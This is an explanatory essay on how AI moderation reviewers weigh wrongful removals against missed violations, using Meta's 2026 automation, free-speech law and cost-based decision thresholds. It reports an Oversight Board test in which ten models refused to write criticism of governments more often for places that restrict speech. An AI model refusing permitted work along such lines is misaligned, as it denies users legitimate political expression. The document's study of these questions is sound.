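# How an AI reviewer should decide whether to hold back human speech under uncertainty

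## What an AI reviewer decides and how it can be wrong

Content moderation means deciding which posts, comments and other messages may stay on an online platform. Software has done part of this work for many years, through spam filters, lists of banned words, and hash-matching, which compares an uploaded file with a database of known illegal ones. EFF (2026), an American digital-rights organisation, notes that Facebook still described its use of AI against violent extremist material as "fairly recent" in 2017. The pandemic of 2020 led platforms to rely on automation much more, because they suddenly had fewer human moderators and many more people online. Most recently, platforms have begun to use large language models, the technology behind chatbots. A platform can give a model a post and a set of rules written in ordinary prose, and the model returns a verdict.

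An AI reviewer judges human speech against a written policy, before or after publication. This differs from a chatbot refusing to write something. If a chatbot declines to write an insult, the user can still write one, but a reviewer that removes an insult takes away something a person has already chosen to say. Evidence about chatbot refusals therefore may not apply to reviewers.

### From post to outcome

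Suppose a user writes this in the week of an election: "They stole the last one. Thursday, 6 pm, outside the counting centre. Let's make sure they can't do it again." The platform's policy forbids intimidating election workers and making false claims about how officials count votes.

The reviewer receives the post, the policy and any context the platform supplies. *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, by the Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026), lists the inputs as the content, the platform's rules, the rules that individual Reddit communities add, and a stock of precedents. For the counting-centre post, the surrounding conversation matters at least as much. The post's last sentence is an invitation to watch the count if it appears under a party's appeal for volunteer observers, but it could be a call to intimidate election workers if it appears under a list of their home addresses.

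From these inputs the reviewer forms a judgement, commonly some written reasoning, a verdict, and perhaps an estimated probability that the post breaks the policy. The platform sets a threshold, the probability above which the reviewer changes its action. Four actions are open to it:

- It can pass the post, which means publishing it or letting it stand.
- It can hold the post, which means removing it, blocking it or keeping it from appearing.
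- It can escalate, which means sending the case to a person for decision.
- It can abstain, which means giving no verdict, so that a default chosen in advance settles what happens.

Whether abstaining is cautious depends on what happens to the post by default. Publishing it may let the crowd gather, while withholding it until someone complains may delay it until Friday, when it is of no use to anyone.

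Short of removing a post, platforms can label it, switch off sharing, or reduce its reach by showing it to fewer people. In October 2026 the campaign of Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, went to the country's electoral court and accused Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, of restricting the sharing of some of his posts. Wallace (2026), in *Meta says automation wrongly took down No Kings. It's automating more anyway*, reports that Meta denied treating the candidates unequally and blamed technical errors. Reducing a post's reach restricts it less than removal does, but the author may never notice and so may never object.

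The reviewer can make two kinds of error. It makes a false hold when it holds back speech that does not break the policy, and a false pass when it lets through speech that does. Both definitions take the policy as given, so a reviewer that correctly applies an unjust rule makes neither error.

Older moderation tools leaned heavily towards false holds, at least where people checked their decisions. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million entries from the moderation logs of 24 Reddit communities and picked out disputes in which two or more moderators took contradictory actions. When a bot acted first, it removed the comment 95% of the time, compared with 31% when a human acted first. In 93% of the disputes that began with a bot and ended with a human, a human approval directly followed the bot's removal. The logs end in November 2022, so these bots were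 not today's language models, and the figures don't show how many bot removals nobody looked at again.

### Four kinds of doubt

A reviewer that reports "60% likely to break the policy" on the counting-centre post could be unsure for quite different reasons.

The reviewer may not know what the post means. "Make sure they can't do it again" could be a call to observe or a call to frighten. Human moderators often have the same trouble. Alipour and colleagues found that about one case in seven was in dispute, often over trolling (posting to provoke) or brigading (a group descending on a community together), where a user's intent is hard to read from the text. They studied mostly political and controversial communities, so the rate may well be lower elsewhere. Translation can also change a comment's meaning. Lula's campaign cited comments calling his opponent, Flávio Bolsonaro, a "futuro presidiário"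 (future prisoner), which Meta's automatic translation had rendered as "future president". A reviewer working from that translation would mistake an insult for support.

An AI reviewer may be unsure what a policy means, such as whether "intimidating" covers a crowd that stands outside a building and shouts. *Ambiguity Collapse by LLMs* (Gur-Arieh, Wang and Fazelpour, 2026) distinguishes ambiguity from vagueness. An ambiguous word has several distinct meanings, as "harmful" can refer to physical, emotional or reputational harm, while a vague word like "tall" has one meaning with no clear boundary. Many policy terms are both. If a platform decides that "harmful" refers to emotional harm, it still has to say how much emotional harm counts. The paper warns that a language model may pick one legitimate reading and present it as the only one.

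Better-written rules remove some of this doubt. When O'Herlihy and Català audited the same 37,286 decisions under three versions of the community rules, written at different levels of detail, the share of cases flagged as ambiguous fell by 10.8 percentage points. *A Contextual Measure of Ambiguity in Prescriptive Text* (2026) proposes finding weak wording by pairing a policy with realistic cases, asking a varied group of raters whether the policy permits each one, and averaging their disagreement. But some rules are loose on purpose. The Reddit researchers defend broad principles, arguing that very specific rules create loopholes and need constant rewriting.

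The reviewer also has to judge whether the post's factual claim, "They stole the last one," is true. Rereading the post or the policy won't settle that. The reviewer needs outside evidence, and its training data may contain none about a recent event.

The last kind of doubt is about values. People could agree that the author wants a loud crowd, that the policy covers loud crowds in some circumstances, and that the claim of theft is false, yet still disagree on whether the freedom to protest should outweigh the election workers' peace of mind. Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, tried to detect such conflicts automatically. They gave five copies of one model different instructions: prevent harm, attend to context, apply community norms, protect free expression, or follow the law. Then they looked for posts on which the copies gave similar reasons but split over whether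 to keep or remove the post. On 1,000 items from a hate-speech collection that preserves each human rater's score, a signal combining similarity of reasons with agreement on the verdict tracked human disagreement modestly better than a count of the split votes did (a correlation of 0.41 against 0.34). Because the five copies are one model and not five people with different values, Wawer and Chudziak read a split only as a sign that the verdict depends on the perspective in the prompt.

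These doubts are worth keeping apart because they call for different remedies. More context may settle what a post means, a clearer rule may settle what the policy means, and evidence may settle a claim of fact. A conflict of values needs someone with the authority to decide which value comes first, and making the model more capable does not give it that authority. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) makes the related argument that moderation includes deliberation, appeals and interpreting a community's broader values, so a written policy in a prompt covers only part of the job.

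It also matters for counting errors. A contested post is one on which informed people applying the same policy disagree, so there is no agreed answer for judging whether a hold was false. O'Herlihy and Català examined 6,760 cases in which a model and Reddit's human moderators had reached different decisions. Ordinary scoring would count all of them as the model's mistakes. Their audit found that the written rules could not support the model's decision in only 19.4% of cases. In the other 80.6%, the decision had a defensible basis in the rules, either because they allowed both outcomes or because the moderators had applied an unwritten norm. The 80.6% figure deserves some suspicion, since the auditor was itself a language model and cleared any decision it found "plausibly defensible". Even if the true share were half as large, a plain comparison with human verdicts would badly misstate how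 often the reviewer was wrong.

### Why rare violations produce many false holds

Even if every post had a right answer, the number of false holds would still depend heavily on the base rate, which is the share of all speech under review that breaks the policy.

Take 1,000,000 posts, of which 1% break the policy. The reviewer catches 90% of the violations and wrongly holds 2% of everything else.

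| | Held | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breaks the policy | 9,000 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Does not break it | 19,800 | 970,200 | 990,000 |
| All posts | 28,800 | 971,200 | 1,000,000 |

Of the 28,800 posts the reviewer holds, 19,800 (69%) are innocent. Wrongly held posts outnumber correctly held ones by more than two to one because the 2% error rate applies to a group 99 times larger than the group of violators. Overall accuracy gives almost no warning of this problem. This reviewer judges 97.9% of posts correctly, and a reviewer that passed every post would judge 99% correctly.

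In general, with base rate *b*, catch rate *c* and false-hold rate *f* (the share of innocent posts held), the innocent share of all holds is

*f*(1 − *b*) / [*f*(1 − *b*) + *cb*].

If the base rate rises to 10% and the reviewer stays the same, the innocent share drops to about 17%. This is one reason a reviewer may do much better on posts that users have reported than on everything a platform publishes, although innocent posts that attract reports are probably harder to judge. To reduce the innocent share to 10% at the original base rate, the reviewer would have to hold back only about one in a thousand innocent posts.

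Meta's published figures are close to that level. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), the company removed less than 1% of the hundreds of billions of items people produced on Facebook and Instagram that quarter, and removed less than 0.1% incorrectly. About one removal in ten was a mistake. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) reports that around 91% of removals on Facebook and 92% on Instagram were correct at the end of June 2026. These figures are far better than the example's, but an error rate just under 0.1% would still mean nearly 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion posts.

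### Meta's move to language models in 2026

Those removals came from a mixture of older software, human reviewers and, increasingly, language models. In March 2026, Meta announced in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) that it would deploy more advanced AI across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside vendors, the contract firms that employ many moderators. It reported that in early tests the new systems caught twice as much prohibited sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Meta promised to deploy the models only once they consistently outperformed existing methods, and to have people make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts.

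By June, language models had replaced human reviewers for about half of review requests, and Meta was aiming for 90% or more in some categories of violation by the end of the year, according to *Financial Times* reporting cited by Wallace. Meta defends the change by saying that its models make 13% fewer mistakes than human reviewers and find 10% more violations. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) adds that the models learned partly from human reviewers' past decisions on appeals, so they may have picked up those reviewers' habits as well as their skill.

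In June, Meta insiders complained that the models were blocking or hiding harmless posts, that the rollout was too fast, and that the company had too few measures of performance. Meta rejected this. In November, staff told the *Guardian* that the systems handled nuance badly, especially outside English, and that "skeleton teams" were left to deal with the results. One of them, quoted in *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), said it had become much harder to reach anyone who could help with a difficult case. In July, *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) reported that people who lost accounts by mistake could often appeal only to more AI, which fits poorly with the promise Meta made in March.

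The staff accounts are anonymous and don't include error rates. An outside count is consistent with them. *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026) reports that the monitoring group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, compared with 210 in all of 2025. But that count depends on who reports to the group, and it doesn't separate wrongful takedowns from justified ones. Meta's figures are averages from its own tests.

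### What an average error figure leaves out

Meta and its critics could both be right. Suppose human reviewers make 100 mistakes, 90 of them on scams and nudity and 10 on political posts. A model that makes 67 mistakes on scams and nudity and 20 on political posts makes 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many on political posts. These numbers are invented, but they are consistent with the published average. The same arithmetic applies to languages, countries and political camps. A systematic difference in error rates between comparable posts from different political camps is called viewpoint skew. Soon after the March announcement, the co-chairs of the Oversight Board, the body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, urged the company to publish test results showing how the models perform across cultures and conflict zones (Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, *Meta's Latest Approach Helps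 Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*).

"13% fewer" is also relative to a human error rate that isn't given. It could mean that the models get 8.7 decisions in 100 wrong where human reviewers get 10, or 26 where they get 30.

An average error rate also doesn't show when mistakes happened. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) describes the rate of mistakes in the last quarter of 2025 as consistent, except for a very brief period when a bug more than doubled the number of false holds. A short failure can do most of its harm within hours. On 17 October 2026, Meta suspended the Instagram account of No Kings, an American protest coalition, for about 90 minutes at the height of a national day of action to encourage early voting. In a quarterly error rate, that suspension counts no more than the wrongful removal of a holiday photo.

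Finally, someone has to decide what counts as a mistake. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples content it has acted against and has people label each item as violating or not. Sometimes two people label an item, and a third breaks any tie. This method measures only false holds, because posts that the reviewer wrongly passed never enter the sample. It also assumes that every contested post has a single right answer. If two labellers disagree about the counting-centre post, the third one's vote determines whether its removal is recorded as a success or an error.

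## Whether a wrongful hold is worse than a missed violation

An error count treats a false hold and a false pass as one mistake each, but few people would call them equally bad. Defenders of free speech usually say that a reviewer in doubt should let the speech through. That conclusion rests on three premises:

- A false hold harms the speaker and everyone who would have heard them.
- People seldom notice a false hold, so it tends to stay in place.
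- Other people can often answer a false pass, or the platform can remove the post later.

Not every kind of speech meets all of these conditions. When one does, passing a doubtful post risks a harm that somebody can repair, while holding it risks a harm that may go unnoticed.

### The case for passing speech in doubt

A wrongful hold harms the audience as well as the speaker. The classic source on the harm to the audience is John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill argued that people who suppress an opinion may be wrong about it, and that they "exclude every other person from the means of judging". He therefore called all silencing of discussion "an assumption of infallibility". He thought that stifling an opinion would be an evil even if we could be sure it was false, because people who never hear their beliefs challenged forget the reasons for them.

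Mill anticipated the objection that everyone has to act on judgements that may be wrong. A reviewer relies on a fallible judgement whether it passes a post or holds it. Mill answered that we may act on our opinions only because other people remain free to contradict them. This supports the case more strongly than the point about certainty alone, because anyone can read a wrongly passed post and complain, whereas a wrongful hold removes the evidence of the mistake from public view.

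False holds are hard to notice because readers can't report a post they never saw. The platform can recheck a sample of its holds, as Meta does, but this only estimates how often it holds posts wrongly. Wrongly held posts outside the sample stay down.

A false hold may also silence people whose own posts were never held. The legal scholar Frederick Schauer gave the standard account of this "chilling effect" in *Fear, Risk and the First Amendment* (1978). *Understanding Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2022) explains that the account starts from the fact that courts make mistakes. Some people keep quiet even when they know a statement is lawful, because a court might find otherwise and because of the cost of defending themselves. The US Supreme Court had already reasoned this way in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), which concerned an Alabama libel rule that made critics of officials guarantee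 the truth of every factual claim. The Court thought that critics under such a rule would "steer far wider of the unlawful zone".

Schauer used decision theory to argue that, because any legal rule will sometimes produce errors, lawmakers should write rules whose errors do the least harm. Leslie Kendrick's *Speech, Intent, and the Chilling Effect* (2013) describes how this works in libel law, where courts give "strategic protection" to some false statements, such as those made in good faith, so that people who aren't certain of their facts will still publish true ones. A reviewer that followed the same reasoning would accept more false passes to make fewer false holds.

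Schauer, though, assumes rather than shows that wrongly restricting speech harms society more than wrongly protecting it. *The Chilling Effect and the Problem of Private Action* (Youn, 2013) quotes a passage in which he takes this as given, "by hypothesis". Someone who rejects the hypothesis can accept the rest of his argument and conclude that doubtful speech should be taken down.

The theory's psychological assumptions are also doubtful. Penney cites many experiments in which people don't weigh costs and benefits the way the theory assumes, and notes that they often don't know the law. Kendrick accepts that chilling is probably real but doubts that anyone can measure it well enough to choose one legal rule over another. Online, the penalty is usually far smaller than a libel judgment, but users face it much more often. Penney's own theory predicts that more personal threats chill speech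 more, and a notice about one's own post is personal. Some chilling therefore seems likely, but its size is unknown.

The case for letting speech through when in doubt can be made without appealing to a chilling effect. As Youn points out, a censor who bans a film prevents the screening rather than chilling it. Holding a post likewise blocks that speech directly, whether or not it deters other users.

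### Where later correction fails

The premise that the harm from a missed violation can be repaired later is the one that fails most easily. If a post gives a judge's correct home address, there is nothing to rebut. Deleting the post doesn't make the few hundred people who have already seen it forget the address, and one of them may drive there. A threat does much of its harm when the target reads it. Removing it may spare the target a second reading, but it doesn't take away the fear.

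Incitement can cause harm before anyone has time to answer it. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for bad speech is more speech, provided there is time for discussion to work. There isn't enough time when a crowd is already outside the building. Mill drew a similar line. He would let a newspaper print that corn dealers starve the poor, but would allow the state to punish someone who said the same thing to an angry mob outside a corn dealer's house.

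Late removal is even less effective once people have copied a post, because deleting the original leaves the copies up. The legal scholar Evelyn Douek notes in *Governing Online Speech* (2021) that after the 2019 massacre at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, people altered the video of the attack to evade detection and uploaded at least 800 visually distinct variants to Facebook.

A false hold can be grave and permanent too, so the fact that a false pass would be grave and permanent isn't enough to justify a hold. If someone wrote, "Stay away from 14 Station Road, a man is shooting from the window," a reviewer that applied a ban on private addresses literally would hold a warning that could save lives.

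The counting-centre post is a harder case because neither error can be corrected afterwards. If the post calls for volunteer observers, holding it past six on Thursday makes it useless, even if an appeal later succeeds. If it calls on people to frighten election workers, allowing it until then does the damage. The reviewer has to compare how bad and how likely each error is, and perhaps look for a milder step, such as limiting the post's spread while a person reads the conversation around it.

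The word "likely" can also mislead, because a reviewer's estimate that a post is 70% likely to break the policy doesn't measure the risk of harm. Schauer's *Is It Better to Be Safe than Sorry* (2009) separates two sorts of doubtful case. When someone burns a cross beside a Black family's home, nobody doubts that the act causes fear, and the only question is whether the law may intervene. When someone advocates terrorism, it is uncertain whether the words will lead to any violence at all. A post that reveals a stranger's home address may almost certainly break the policy, though in most cases nobody will go there. An ambiguous threat may be only 20% likely to break the policy but dangerous if it does.

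Whether a wrongful hold is worse than a missed violation depends on the rule. A reviewer in doubt should pass a heated opinion or a rude joke, because a missed violation does little damage, readers can reply, and the platform can act later. Holding an apparent threat or a published address makes sense at a much lower probability of a violation, provided that someone checks soon. A short formula can set the threshold for each rule, but somebody first has to judge how much harm each kind of mistake does.

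### Hate speech and the silencing of its targets

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron disputes that society can comfortably absorb missed violations. In *The Harm in Hate Speech* (2012), he argues that members of vulnerable minorities depend on a general assurance that they can go to school, to work and to the shops as people whose equal standing is not in question. Posters, leaflets and web pages that attack a group wear away this assurance. They signal to the group that it isn't welcome, and to other bigots that others share their views. Waldron distinguishes this harm from hurt feelings, which he doesn't think the law should protect people from.

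If he is right, the harm accumulates like pollution, so a street full of posters does a lot of harm even though each one does little. A reviewer that checks only whether each post does serious harm on its own could pass every post and still let the harm build up. Replies from other users don't help as much as free-speech theory suggests, because people who have to win an argument about their equal standing have already lost some of the assurance of it.

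Waldron's argument doesn't mean that a reviewer should hold doubtful posts. He defends having rules against hate speech, and someone can support such a rule but still want clear evidence before applying it to a particular post. His argument also concerns visible, lasting material, so a post that a platform removes within the hour adds little to the harm. An ambiguous post presumably threatens the assurance less than an unmistakable one. Coded insults are an exception, because their targets understand them and moderators may not. Waldron gives platforms a good reason to assess missed hate speech in aggregate and remove persistent clusters of it, but a weaker reason to hold a single borderline post.

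Another objection is that abuse silences its targets. A woman who receives threats whenever she writes about politics may stop writing about it, so a missed violation can also suppress speech. *Free Speech Consequentialism* describes a growing body of scholarship which holds that American law fails to account properly for the harms speech causes. Defenders of free speech ought to care about the harm of silencing because it is itself a loss of speech.

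Youn examines a legal version of the problem. In *Doe v. Reed* (2010), people who had signed a Washington State petition against partnership benefits for same-sex couples wanted to stop the state from releasing their names and addresses, which activists planned to put online. The signatories feared harassment. The Supreme Court upheld disclosure in general by eight votes to one, but left open an exemption for signatories who could show a specific threat. A lower court later found little evidence of one. Youn argues that Schauer's preference for speech gives no guidance in this case, because shielding the signatories protects their political activity but restricts the activists, journalists and voters who want to discuss who signed.

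Her solution is to separate lawful reactions, such as criticism and boycotts, from unlawful ones, such as threats and violence, and to let courts step in only against the unlawful ones. That distinction works fairly well for a reviewer too. Harsh criticism may well discourage somebody from posting again, but that is no reason to hold the criticism. A threat is different because missing it may stop the target from posting and take away their peace of mind.

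The silencing argument has the same weakness as Schauer's, because nobody can count the posts that people were too afraid to write, whether they feared the moderator or a mob. A platform that demands hard numbers for one kind of silence and accepts the other without them has decided in advance which error is worse.

### How the law treats the same doubt

Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protects the freedom to seek, receive and impart information and ideas. Governments may restrict it only by law, and only where necessary to protect other people's rights or reputations, national security, public order, public health or morals. The UN committee that interprets the treaty says the government must show what the threat is and how the speech is directly connected to it, so doubt on either point counts against the restriction. But Article 20 requires governments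 to prohibit advocacy of national, racial or religious hatred that amounts to incitement to discrimination, hostility or violence.

The treaty binds the 173 states that are party to it. *Algorithmic Arbitrariness in Content Moderation* (Gomez, Machado and colleagues, 2024) notes that it imposes no direct obligations on companies, though laws such as the EU's Digital Services Act apply some of its principles to them. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) relies instead on the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, under which companies have a responsibility to respect human rights. The Guiding Principles aren't a treaty, and no court enforces them against Meta, but the Board uses them to apply Article 19 when it reviews Meta's decisions.

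Chiao and Harel (2023), in *Content Moderation Online*, contrast preventing objectionable speech with condemning it afterwards through punishment. A person who faces punishment can still choose to speak and take the consequences, but a person whose post a reviewer blocks cannot. American courts, which have long dealt with film censors, are especially suspicious of government schemes that block speech beforehand, which they call prior restraints.

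In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the Supreme Court heard the case of a cinema operator who had shown a film without first submitting it to the state's censors. The Court allowed advance review, but required the censor to prove that a film was unprotected, and to license it or go to court within a short, fixed time. A judge then had to rule promptly. These safeguards bind American governments, not private companies, but a platform could copy them. For example, a doubtful hold could lapse after a few hours unless someone confirmed it. That would suit a borderline political post much better than a post revealing someone's address.

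The EU's Court of Justice ruled on automated review in *Poland v Parliament and Council* (C-401/19, 2022). EU copyright law requires large sharing platforms to make best efforts to keep certain protected works off their services, which in practice often means filtering uploads. Poland argued that this violated freedom of expression. The Court upheld the law but read it narrowly. It said that a filter that might not distinguish adequately between lawful and unlawful uploads, and so might block lawful ones, would be incompatible with freedom of expression. The law also cannot require a platform to block material if the platform would need to make an independent legal assessment to establish infringement.

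In effect, doubtful uploads stay up. The ruling binds the EU's institutions and its member states when they apply the directive, and it affects platforms through national copyright law. It may not extend well beyond copyright, because a film studio can usually recover money for a few days of unlawful copying, but a person in hiding can't make a published address secret again.

Private platforms in the United States have much more freedom. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) concerned Florida and Texas laws that limited how platforms could moderate posts. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts hadn't examined everything the laws covered. *Chill* (2026), a law review article, criticises this approach to challenges against entire laws as too strict. The majority also said that when a platform selects and arranges other people's posts according to its own standards, as in Facebook's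 main feed, it engages in expression that the First Amendment protects. A state can't override those choices merely because it wants a better balance of views.

The constitutional rule that governments should err on the side of speech doesn't oblige a private platform to do the same, and the platform's own rights limit how far a state can force it to. Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human being has made an expressive choice that the Constitution protects if a platform simply tells a language model to remove "hateful" content and the model determines what that means. The case left that question open.

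### Choosing among error rates

On 6 March 2020, Facebook banned advertisements for medical face masks to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, its automated systems were obstructing volunteers who sewed masks for hospital staff, while scammers' mask advertisements continued to get through.

Douek uses this episode to argue that nobody can judge moderation by asking whether each decision was right. A court hears one speaker at a time, but a platform decides how to treat millions of posts when it designs its system. At any given level of technical skill, it can usually catch more violations only by holding more innocent posts. It can decide which error rates are reasonable and which kind of error it prefers. In Douek's reading, that choice was settled once in American free-speech law, almost entirely in favour of speech. She wants platforms to weigh the harms on both sides,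 be candid about their error rates, and use milder remedies than removal where those are enough.

Her account of American law is a little too simple. *Chill* explains that courts will strike down an overbroad law if it prohibits a substantial amount of protected speech relative to its legitimate scope. So even here judges compare quantities, and a law that wrongly restricts some speech can still stand.

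Her main point still holds, as an example shows. The reviewer described earlier made 19,800 false holds and 1,000 false passes across a million posts. Suppose the platform demands stronger evidence before a hold, so that false holds fall to 4,950 and false passes rise to 3,000. This avoids 14,850 wrongful holds but misses 2,000 more violations, a rate of about seven wrongful holds avoided for each additional missed violation. Any standard of evidence sets a rate like this, even if the platform never discusses it. Here, the trade is excellent if the violations are spam, but probably not if they are home addresses posted by stalkers.

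A good average doesn't help the person whose post the reviewer wrongly held. Douek answers that no legal system guarantees an accurate decision in every case, and that procedural protection should be stronger when the consequences are graver, so someone who loses an account should get more of it than someone whose post receives a label. That seems right, but companies can also use the inevitability of error to excuse errors that more care would have prevented. Douek observes that platforms' claims about the accuracy of their tools are unverified. Her approach needs error rates that outsiders can check, as well as individual complaints, because they are often how people discover that something has gone wrong. In Tech Policy Press' *A Conversation with evelyn douek*, she calls decisions about individual posts "really, really important", though she also argues that public debate focuses on them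 too much.

### When one model makes every decision

Error rates don't show whether the same kinds of posts are repeatedly misjudged, which matters more as language models replace moderators. Ten thousand people who each misjudge 2% of innocent posts will make different mistakes, while one model with the same error rate will tend to repeat a mistake wherever the same kind of post appears.

If two platforms with the same policy replace separate moderators with one model that has the same error rate, the expected number of false holds doesn't change, but an innocent post is more likely to be held on both. If two moderators err independently 2% of the time, both will hold the same innocent post in one case out of 2,500. If both platforms use the same model and it gives the same verdict each time, the figure is one in 50. Real moderators share manuals, training and prejudices, so the true gap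 is smaller. The shared model can still keep a harmless slogan off both sites, and an appeal decided by the same model may well fail for the same reason.

Chance can determine which mistakes a reviewer repeats. Gomez and colleagues trained language models to detect toxic text several times, changing only the random seed, an arbitrary number that sets the model's starting point. The models were about equally accurate, but for around 30% of texts, the verdict could change with the seed. Human raters had agreed unanimously on some of these texts. The models were small by today's standards, so the 30% figure shouldn't be applied to current reviewers. But whatever the exact figure, when a platform uses one such model everywhere, chance determines the verdict on those texts for all its users.

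Using a different company's model may help less than one would hope. The Oversight Board asked ten commercial models to write flyers and poems criticising governments and leaders. On average, they refused 34% of requests about places that restrict speech and 14% of requests about places that permit it. The Board warns that such a bias can spread to every product built on a model. The test measured refusals to write, so it doesn't show that the same models would hold criticism written by people. But the models came from five companies, which suggests that separate developers can end up with similar biases.

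An auditor can find the pattern in ten thousand wrongful holds of one slogan, and a single correction can fix them all, whereas the scattered mistakes of ten thousand moderators are much harder to trace. A shared model also repeats its false passes, so once abusers learn which wording gets a threat through, they can use it on every site that relies on that model. Correlated errors are therefore a poor argument for simply passing more speech.

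They are a good reason to demand more evidence before deployment and to have a person or a different system check contested holds. The demand for evidence should grow with the share of public speech the model controls. An error rate that is tolerable in one of hundreds of forums, where members can easily go elsewhere, may be intolerable in a model that reviews most of a country's political conversation.

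## Turning the costs of error into a decision to pass, hold or escalate

Once a platform has assigned a cost to each kind of mistake, it can calculate what to do with a doubtful post. The method comes from work on machines that read printed text, where a smudged character might be a 3 or an 8. In *An optimum character recognition system using decision functions* (1957), C. K. Chow gave each consequence of the machine's decisions a weight in advance, then worked out which rule for classifying or rejecting characters had the lowest expected cost. His later paper, *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), showed how the error rate falls as the machine rejects more characters.

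In the simplest version of Chow's rule, every error carries a penalty of 1 and declining to answer carries a smaller one. If the penalty for declining is 0.2, the machine should answer only when its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that it makes no difference whether that likelihood is 88% or 96%, since the machine answers either way. A reviewer therefore needs to determine only which side of a threshold each post falls on, not its exact probability.

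### The three-way rule

A reviewer needs a separate cost for each kind of error. Four symbols are enough:

- *p* is the probability that the post breaks the policy.
- *m* is the cost of a false pass (a missed violation).
- *w* is the cost of a false hold (a wrongful one).
- *r* is the cost of having a person review the post.

If correct decisions carry no loss, passing the post has an expected loss of *mp*, holding it has an expected loss of *w*(1 − *p*), and escalating it has a loss of *r*. The reviewer chooses the action with the smallest expected loss. Yadav (2026), in *Two Uncertainties Are Not One*, applies these three losses to the moderation of online comments. Yadav treats the human reviewer's decision as authoritative, so escalation has a single fixed loss. If human reviewers also make mistakes, *r* has to include the expected loss from those mistakes.

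Suppose first that nobody is available to take escalated posts. Holding is cheaper than passing when *w*(1 − *p*) is less than *mp*, which means when

*p* > *w* / (*m* + *w*).

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a false pass is five times as bad as a false hold, the threshold drops to one in six, or about 0.167. Only the ratio between the two costs matters here, so doubling both leaves the threshold the same. Elkan (2001) derives the general formula for two-way decisions in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*.

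Now add a human reviewer. Passing is cheaper than escalating when *p* is below *r*/*m*, and holding is cheaper than escalating when *p* is above 1 − *r*/*w*. Posts between those two values go to a person. There is a gap between them only if

*r* < *mw* / (*m* + *w*).

Escalation is never worthwhile if review costs more than the right-hand side, which is the highest possible decision risk (the expected cost of the best automatic action). Decision risk peaks when passing and holding have the same expected cost. When both errors cost 1, the maximum is 0.5, because the better action is wrong at most half the time.

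In this example, review costs 0.5. A "safety-first" reviewer assigns a cost of 5 to a false pass and 1 to a false hold. It therefore passes a post when the probability that the post should be held is below 0.1 (0.5/5), escalates from 0.1 to 0.5, and holds above 0.5 (1 − 0.5/1). A "speech-first" reviewer reverses the two costs, so it passes below 0.5, escalates from 0.5 to 0.9, and holds above 0.9. The table gives the expected costs of passing, holding and escalating, in that order.

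| *p* | Safety-first costs | Action | Speech-first costs | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.25 / 0.95 / 0.50 | pass | 0.05 / 4.75 / 0.50 | pass |
| 0.30 | 1.50 / 0.70 / 0.50 | escalate | 0.30 / 3.50 / 0.50 | pass |
| 0.70 | 3.50 / 0.30 / 0.50 | hold | 0.70 / 1.50 / 0.50 | escalate |
| 0.95 | 4.75 / 0.05 / 0.50 | hold | 0.95 / 0.25 / 0.50 | hold |

At *p* = 0.7, the same model with the same policy holds the post on one platform and sends it to a person on the other. The same happens to the counting-centre post at 60%.

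The reviewer sometimes sends a person a post it is fairly sure about and decides a less certain one itself. Under safety-first costs, it holds a post at 0.55 without asking anyone, although that is close to a coin toss. It sends a post at 0.15 to a person, even though it is 85% sure that the post is innocent. This is because wrongly passing the second post would cost 5, while wrongly holding the first would cost 1.

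Costs can also vary from post to post. Elkan's example is a bank deciding whether to approve a card payment, where approving a fraudulent one costs the bank the amount of the payment. For a post, the nearest equivalent is probably the size of the audience. Suppose a post's audience is large enough to make both mistakes four times as costly, but a person takes no longer to read it. The safety-first costs become 20 and 4. The threshold without escalation stays at one in six, but the range for escalation widens from 0.1–0.5 to 0.025–0.875. So a platform with little human review available should spend much of it on posts that many people will see.

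All of this assumes that *p* is right. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule is no longer optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors.

### Labels and reduced reach

Labelling a post or reducing its reach stops part of the harm if the post breaks the policy and does part of the damage of a hold if it doesn't. Let *s* be the share of the false-pass cost that remains, and *t* the share of the false-hold cost that the action imposes on an innocent post. Its expected cost is

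*smp* + *tw*(1 − *p*).

This action beats passing when the harm it prevents, (1 − *s*)*mp*, is greater than the burden it puts on innocent speech, *tw*(1 − *p*). It beats holding when the harm it lets through, *smp*, is less than the burden it spares, (1 − *t*)*w*(1 − *p*). Both can be true of the same post only if *s* + *t* is less than 1, which means the share of the harm it prevents must be larger than the share of the speaker's loss it causes.

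Suppose, using invented figures, that reducing a post's reach leaves a fifth of the harm and does a fifth of the damage of a hold. Under safety-first costs, the expected cost for a post at *p* = 0.2 would be 1 to pass, 0.8 to hold, 0.5 to escalate and 0.36 to limit its reach. The reviewer would now pass posts below about 0.05, limit their reach from there to 0.375, escalate from 0.375 to 0.5, and hold the rest. It would limit the reach of most posts in the range that previously went to people, along with a few that it would have passed.

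For some rules, no milder action meets the condition. A label on a post that reveals someone's home address doesn't reduce the danger at all, so *s* is 1. Reducing the post's reach helps only a little if one determined reader is enough to do the harm. A label is better suited to an exaggerated claim about a new tax, since it may correct most readers while leaving the author's words up.

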